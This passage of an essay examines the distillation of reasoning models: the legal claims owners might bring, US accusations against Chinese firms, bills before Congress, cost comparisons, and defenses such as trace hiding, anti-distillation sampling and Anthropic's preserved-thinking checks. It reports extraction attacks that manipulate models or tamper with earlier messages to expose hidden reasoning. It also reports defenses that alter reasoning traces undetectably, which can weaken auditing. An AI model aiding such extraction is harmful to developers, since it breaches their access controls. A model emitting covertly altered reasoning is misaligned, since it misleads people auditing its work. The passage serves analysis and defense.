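The companies also trained their models on other people's work, generally without permission. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes them as seeing "a certain hypocrisy" in defending this as fair use while trying to stop others from doing the same. Johnson notes that media organizations and artists are suing several US developers over their training data. The companies may also have trained on each other's material. Henderson and Lemley cite press reports that OpenAI used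 videos from Google's YouTube and that Google used text generated by GPT-4, which Google denied.

Inconsistency weakens the owner's moral claim, especially when the owner disclaims ownership of the text it wants to control, but it does not invalidate the contract. Google, for example, says in its API terms that it "won't claim ownership" of generated content.

A ban on competing models can also be broad, because a general-purpose model competes with almost any other. Henderson and Lemley argue that such terms discourage good-faith research and restrict competition. For reasoning traces, though, the harm to science in 2025 seems to have been small, since the best teacher the OpenThoughts team found, QwQ-32B, was an open-weight model. A ban is more of an obstacle to researchers who want to study a closed model as a teacher, as the s1 team did when it tried traces from Claude 3.7, because they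 can't use an open-weight model instead.

### What a court might enforce

In the United States, an owner could try to base a claim on copyright, contract or trade secret law.

Copyright gives the teacher's owner the least protection, because it covers works by human authors and no human writes a reasoning trace. Henderson and Lemley conclude that model outputs are largely not copyrightable. They doubt that the weights are either, since these are long lists of numbers with a purely functional role. They also note that developers generally claim no ownership of what their models produce, and that some assign the rights to the user.

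Contract is the more promising basis for a claim because it can restrict what a customer does with material that nobody owns, but it has two weaknesses.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley observe that if a customer posts model outputs online, a competitor can train on them without having accepted the terms of service. With the s1 dataset, for example, Google could in principle bring a contract claim against the people who queried Gemini, but someone who only downloads the 1,000 published traces has not agreed to Google's terms.

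The other weakness is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is mostly state law, while copyright is federal, and Congress left some material free for anyone to copy. If a contract forbids copying that material, a court may find that the company is using state law to create a private copyright. Courts disagree about this, so the same term might be enforceable in one part of the country and not in another. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competition are especially vulnerable, because antitrust law and the doctrine of copyright misuse also count against them.

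A trade secret claim requires that the information be valuable because it is secret, that its owner made reasonable efforts to protect it, and that someone obtained it by improper means. Gemini displayed its traces to every customer who used the API, so Google could hardly call them secret. The model's weights are secret, but a student trained on traces does not contain them, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering by itself as improper. Google's contract forbids reverse engineering, which makes that defense less certain. OpenAI would have a better argument about o1's traces because it hid them.

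Henderson and Lemley expect limited help from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or from the copyright rules against bypassing technical locks. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports new legislation, says in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) that the hacking and trade secret laws are probably insufficient against organized foreign campaigns.

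When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had enforced their terms only by suspending accounts, and none had sued for damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley consider the cost of litigation a poor explanation, given how large these companies are, and suspect that doubts about the legal case matter more. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit than let companies do it through their terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses stronger remedies for AI contracts in general, including voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

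On this analysis, Google has a stronger claim against the s1 team than against the people who used the team's data, but even that claim would be uncertain. The Berkeley group is in a similar position with OpenAI, although OpenAI would struggle to show that it lost anything when GPT-4o-mini reformatted another company's reasoning.

### Accusations against Chinese companies

The public dispute has mainly concerned commercial rivals. Henderson and Lemley recount that similarities between R1's outputs and o1's led to accusations of "IP theft" in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. The accusers included OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Melissa Holyoak, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned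 by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-generated text.

The accusation also matters for the academic projects, because Bespoke-Stratos, s1.1 and the early OpenThoughts datasets all used R1's traces, and DeepSeek can grant only the rights it has. But if Henderson and Lemley are right that a model's terms do not bind people who later receive its outputs, a breach by DeepSeek would not make these projects liable to OpenAI, because they had no agreement with OpenAI about those traces.

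In February 2026 OpenAI repeated its complaint in a memo to US lawmakers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and also mentioned university research labs. Google complained the same week of a campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers.

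Anthropic published more detailed figures on February 23, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the activity involved coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies.

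s1 trained on 1,000 traces but collected answers to about 59,000 questions. Anthropic's complaint covers some 270 times that many exchanges, but the number it attributes to DeepSeek alone is only two and a half times as large as s1's collection. OpenThoughts used 1.2 million traces, eight times the number of exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, and broke no such rule because its teacher's license allowed the use. Scale alone therefore does not separate academic work from what Anthropic calls an attack. Anthropic also objects to the use of false identities and to competitors using Claude where it had refused to offer it.

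The US government took up the accusations in April, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum saying it had information about foreign entities distilling American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a senior official accused Moonshot in July of covertly using Fable to build its own model, Kimi K3. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.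 They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy but accepted that it has legitimate uses.

Some of the advisory's claims about DeepSeek are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 is based. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September. These models could have contributed only to later versions. The list also omits o1, the model that prompted the original accusation. This does not disprove the wider allegation, but the advisory is weak evidence about how DeepSeek made the version of R1 whose outputs were used to train Bespoke-Stratos.

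China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to CTILS's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*. In July the ministry had gone further and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Distilling those models would not necessarily be a breach, since DeepSeek invites it. Calling the technique neutral also does not address the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

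### Bills before Congress

The main proposal is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House on April 15, 2026. The bill would have the government identify foreign entities that conduct "model extraction attacks", publish their names, and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The president could also freeze their assets in the United States.

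As introduced, the bill defines an attack as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The person must also have circumvented access controls, used false or unauthorized credentials, or violated terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's outputs. Violating such terms is enough, even without deception.

The penalties apply only to foreign persons, so a project like s1, run from American universities, would generally fall outside them. A group at a European or Korean university might be covered, because the bill's definition of an "entity of concern" includes companies based in China and Russia and also any foreign person who conducts such an attack, wherever they live. The bill excludes only training that the terms permit or the owner has authorized, so research is not exempt in itself. A foreign team that repeated the s1 experiment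 with Gemini could argue that its model did not compete with Google's, but whether it could be sanctioned would then depend on the wording of Google's contract. Work with open-weight teachers would not be affected, because the bill protects only closed models.

This is nearly the opposite of what Henderson and Lemley recommend, since it would give government backing to terms that courts might refuse to enforce. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in principle, but in July, after the House Foreign Affairs Committee had amended it, the Center objected that the bill's definition was too broad and relied too heavily on terms of service.

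The committee approved the bill on April 22, according to Just Security, and The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records the vote as 43 to 0. The bill had apparently not become law by November 15, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged the federal government to pass it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

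A second bipartisan bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October 2026. Johnson reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill would not prohibit academic distillation, but NIST's director could designate other individuals or organizations as entities of concern. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes another measure, which would let developers share more information about such attacks.

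The October bill would first require NIST to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing of open models, on which much research depends. This may be the most important part of the bill for academics. A definition based on false identities and evasion would not cover projects like s1. If NIST instead counted any breach of terms as an attack, companies that adopted the standards might block university researchers along with foreign competitors.

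## Whether cheap copying removes a leader's advantage

The Berkeley group reported a cost of $450 for Sky-T1, which covers renting eight H100 chips for 19 hours, or 152 chip-hours at about $3 each. At the same rate, s1's final training run would have cost about $21 for about seven chip-hours, and the team's run on all 59,000 examples would have cost about $1,170 for 394 chip-hours. These sums cover only the last step of the work. Whether copying threatens the companies that build frontier models depends partly on what the earlier steps cost and who has to pay for them again.

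### The full bill

Before the s1 team began, Alibaba had paid to pretrain the student model and Google had paid to build the teacher. The team collected about 59,000 Gemini traces averaging about 3,600 tokens each, or roughly 210 million tokens in all. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the traces would cost about $1,000, or 50 times as much as the final run. To find hard questions, the team also ran Qwen models on more than 100,000 attempts and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade them all. Training on four other selections of the data for comparison took roughly 415 chip-hours, or $1,230. The team gave no cost for failed runs or its own time.

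A second copier escapes most of this.

| Cost | The s1 team | Someone reusing s1's data | Someone copying a newer teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | Alibaba paid | Free download | Free download |
| Building the teacher | Google paid | Nothing | Nothing beyond the price of using it |
| Generating traces | About 59,000 | Nothing | New traces, perhaps only 1,000 |
| Choosing and grading questions | Over 100,000 graded attempts | Nothing | Little, if the old questions are still hard enough |
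| Comparison runs | About 415 chip-hours | Nothing | Some |
| Final training run | About 7 chip-hours | About 7 chip-hours | About 7 chip-hours or more |

The team's s1.1 is an example of the last column, since it needed only 1,000 new traces from R1. Moving to a new subject takes more work, because the copier has to find and test new questions. OpenThoughts ran over 1,000 experiments to choose its recipe, but published it, so others don't have to repeat them.

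### The case that there is no moat

A moat is a competitive advantage that rivals cannot cheaply copy. On the pessimistic view of the frontier companies' position, a reasoning model has no moat once customers can see its output, because a follower can collect examples of the result without having to discover which methods work. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and by January 2025 a university group had matched it in math and code for the price of a cheap laptop.

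The follower can also choose what to copy. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation, chip smuggling and industrial espionage as ways for China to catch up, and notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. A developer can also switch quickly to copying a newer model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

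Each open-weight teacher model makes the next copy easier to train. When the s1 team switched from Gemini's reasoning traces to R1's, they got a better student model, and R1's owner permitted this use. A company can restrict access to its own model, but that does little to protect its lead once a comparable model is free to download.

### The case that the moat survives

The cheap recipes all start with a model that was expensive to pretrain. LIMO's 817 examples did little for an older Qwen model, so a copier depends on somebody continuing to pretrain strong models and give them away. The copier also needs a teacher model that already has the skill. The 2025 projects copied mathematics, code and science, where questions with known answers are plentiful, and their test scores don't measure the other things a commercial model does.

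Reinforcement learning is a further obstacle to copying. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, and that a teacher's text cannot replace it. The model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power. The essay adds that a stronger teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason, so working out how to use them is itself a research problem.

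A follower can copy only models it can query. Frontier companies keep some models internal and use them to produce training data, as Interconnects notes, and outsiders can't collect output from those models. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had just trained a model on o1's answers warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

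### Students beside their teachers

The 2025 scores show how much of a teacher's ability the students acquired. In each pair below, the student's score comes first. API errors made it difficult to test Gemini automatically, so Muennighoff and colleagues typed all 30 AIME problems into its website and left out the two larger tests.

| Student | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
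| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 / 50.0 | 82.4 / 90.6 | 56.8 / 54.5 |
| s1, with budget forcing | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 56.7 / 60.0 | no teacher score | no teacher score |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 / 79.8 | 93.0 / 97.3 | 58.1 / 71.5 |
| s1.1, without budget forcing | DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 / 79.8 | 94.4 / 97.3 | 60.6 / 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 / 79.8 | 94.3 / 97.3 | 62.1 / 71.5 |

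Sky-T1 beat its teacher on GPQA Diamond, but by only four or five questions out of 198, which is within the noise. It also led by less than a point on the medium and hard tiers of LiveCodeBench. Everywhere else in the table, the students scored below their teachers, by amounts that varied by subject. Before training on traces, the student model scored 84.0 on MATH500 and 49.0 on GPQA Diamond. Bespoke-Stratos closed about two thirds of the gap between that model and R1 in mathematics and two fifths in science, while s1.1 closed about three quarters and one half. This is roughly what one would expect if students learn a way of working from traces more readily than they learn facts, although R1 is also a far larger model and can store more facts.

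A student model can still surpass its teacher when distillation is combined with other training. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus.

A newer experiment tested a skill with more commercial value, fixing faults in real software. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained student models on the full reasoning traces of its model Claude Opus 4.8, and that they scored 80.4% on the software test SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 scores 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*. Without the students' starting score, we can't tell how much of their ability came from the traces. Still, a gap of about eight points on a hard practical task suggests that copying works for more than school mathematics.

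### Open-weight and closed models in 2026

If copying were enough to erase a lead, the best open-weight models should have caught up with the best closed ones by now. In July 2026 the software company Cognition published coding results for both kinds. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) also introduced a model Cognition made by giving the open-weight Kimi K2.7 further reinforcement learning. FrontierCode, in the first row, is Cognition's own test.

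| Test | Kimi K2.7 Code (open) | GLM-5.2 (open) | SWE-1.7 (built on Kimi) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1 | 24.5 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 46.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.5 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 84.4 |

The best open model trailed the best closed one by 6 points on Terminal-Bench, 10 on SWE-Bench Multilingual and 16 on FrontierCode. Cognition's SWE-1.7 closed most of the FrontierCode gap. This supports the argument that leaders have no lasting advantage, since Cognition started from a model it had not paid to pretrain. But Cognition also used a large reinforcement learning program, which costs far more than a $21 training run.

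A month later Ornith (2026) announced an open model that scored 86.1 on Terminal-Bench against 85.0 for Opus 4.8, and 56.0 against 59.0 on DeepSWE, another coding test. Cognition had measured Opus 4.8 at 86.9 on Terminal-Bench, so the open model's one-point lead means little, but the two models are plainly close on these two tests. Opus 4.8 is no longer the leading model, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The open model seems to be months rather than years behind the leaders. A lead of months can be very valuable to a company whose customers want the best model available, but much less valuable to one selling a skill that has stopped improving.

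### How much of the catching up is copying

The fact that Chinese open-weight models are close to the leading models does not show how they got there. The broadest evidence on distillation in China is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. It also found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distill American models.

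Before Sky-T1, the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query when computing power is scarce.

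GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper appeared. These examples show developers moving established skills into cheaper models, which is useful to Chinese industry but is not the same as catching up with the most advanced models. The review also concludes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

The people Reuters interviewed disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July was similar. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who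 said the American accusation lacked evidence, some of whom pointed to the model's technical innovations.

An Interconnects essay uses Anthropic's February figures to estimate the amount of data involved. It dismisses the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek as too few to matter. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, it estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with the 20 billion that the open model Olmo 3 used for supervised fine-tuning. According to the essay, that much data could meaningfully improve a model but is not crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities, and probably no one could convert it into a number of months gained. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives one reason the benefit is hard to measure. A developer may use a closed model to write a first batch of data, train a small specialized model on that batch, and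 use the small model to process the data for the final one. By then it is very hard to isolate the original teacher's contribution.

The official's claim is therefore stronger than the public evidence for it. But that evidence gives no reason to think copying is unimportant, and the companies concerned have put a good deal of effort into preventing it and given up some revenue to do so.

### Hiding and summarizing traces

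The simplest protection is to withhold the reasoning traces. OpenAI did this from the start, and according to Interconnects, Google probably stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and gives most users a summary.

In Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8, student models trained on summarized reasoning scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, almost nine points below those trained on the full traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a difference in the same direction for coding and defensive security work. Training on summaries is evidently less effective than training on full traces, but a student that scores 71.8% is still useful.

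Honest users lose a record of what the model did, and researchers lose the kind of access that made s1 possible. The blogger patrick (2026) looked for Claude's reasoning in the logs on his own machine and found a 600-character encrypted signature with no text, as he reports in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*. He warns developers not to promise anyone an audit trail based on those logs. O'Shei argues that a reasoning trace, though not always reliable, often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that users who pay for the tokens should be able to read them.

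### Traces that teach badly

Another approach leaves the traces visible but makes them poor training material. Savani and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Normally a model picks each token according to the probabilities it has computed. Here the program adjusts them first. For every candidate token v it uses a score of the form

log p_T(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + λ Δ(v)

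where p_T is the teacher's own probability and Δ(v) estimates how much a student would suffer on some chosen task after training on that token. The estimate comes from a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the unknown copier's. The teacher then favors tokens that are plausible in context and harmful to learn from. The number λ sets the balance between the two, and at zero the teacher behaves as usual.

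Raising λ protects the traces better but damages the teacher's answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that Antidistillation Sampling and a rival method both lowered the teacher's accuracy on general knowledge tests. The paper's own method rewrites the finished trace instead. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, this cut students' accuracy to about 10%, close to random guessing, while the teacher's accuracy rose.

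A correct final answer does not guarantee a useful trace. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes models defended against distillation that still answer correctly but whose intermediate reasoning has deteriorated, and notes that unnatural reasoning also makes a model less useful to legitimate customers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes limiting the damage by altering only a few influential parts of each trace, so that the trace stays coherent and the change is hard to detect. Such traces would be easier to read, but a customer checking the reasoning could not tell which steps the provider had altered. An honest summary might be better for anyone using traces to audit a model.

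The protection may also be short-lived. *The Distillation Game* used two sets of math problems to test leading defenses against student models that adapt to those defenses. The students recovered substantially more ability than the usual tests had suggested, and the paper concludes that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop". *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches an equally pessimistic conclusion from experiments that included very small models.

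### Preserved thinking

The frontier companies have concentrated on keeping their models' reasoning traces hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, described operators who had been extracting protected reasoning since early July. They had manipulated the model into reproducing the text, without breaking its encryption.

Anthropic addresses this problem with a feature called preserved thinking. During a long conversation with Claude, a program receives the reasoning from each turn as an encrypted block and sends it back with the next request, so that Claude can continue from its earlier work. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* says that distillers commonly alter the earlier conversation to expose the blocks' contents. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block are the same as when Claude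 produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, removes the block. It also checks whether the current model is allowed to read the block, which prevents an older model with weaker safeguards from reading a newer model's reasoning. The first check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026.

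Anthropic also runs classifiers that look for extraction attempts, and it limits and bans accounts that persist. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the new methods together have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports this as a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning tokens. The company describes its evidence as early and can count only the extraction it detects.

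OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported comparable measures in November. Filters check the model's output for leaked reasoning, and the API drops earlier reasoning when someone edits the messages before it. In the company's internal tests, the average success rate of extraction attempts fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Such tests can include only the kinds of attack their designers have thought of.

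Honest developers mainly face extra work. Anthropic's technical documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, lists ordinary practices that now cause errors, such as updating the date in the instructions, shortening old results to save space, or adding a tool halfway through a conversation. Dropping the affected blocks avoids the error, but Claude then works without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. The classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one request in a thousand, according to 许, but Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24, so customers may pay for requests that were blocked by mistake. Anthropic also says it has turned away paying distillers, forgoing trillions of tokens of usage and a meaningful amount of revenue.

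A 99 percent cut in the number of exchanges may still leave enough for a small project. One percent of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic complained of in February is 160,000, more than twice what the s1 team collected from Gemini. The cut matters much more to a company that wants billions of tokens of software work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the student model's capability depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power it has.

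Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar defenses, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model. These measures don't work on open-weight teachers, because anyone can run one privately and keep every trace. A closed model's protections therefore delay copying only until someone releases an open model with the same skill.
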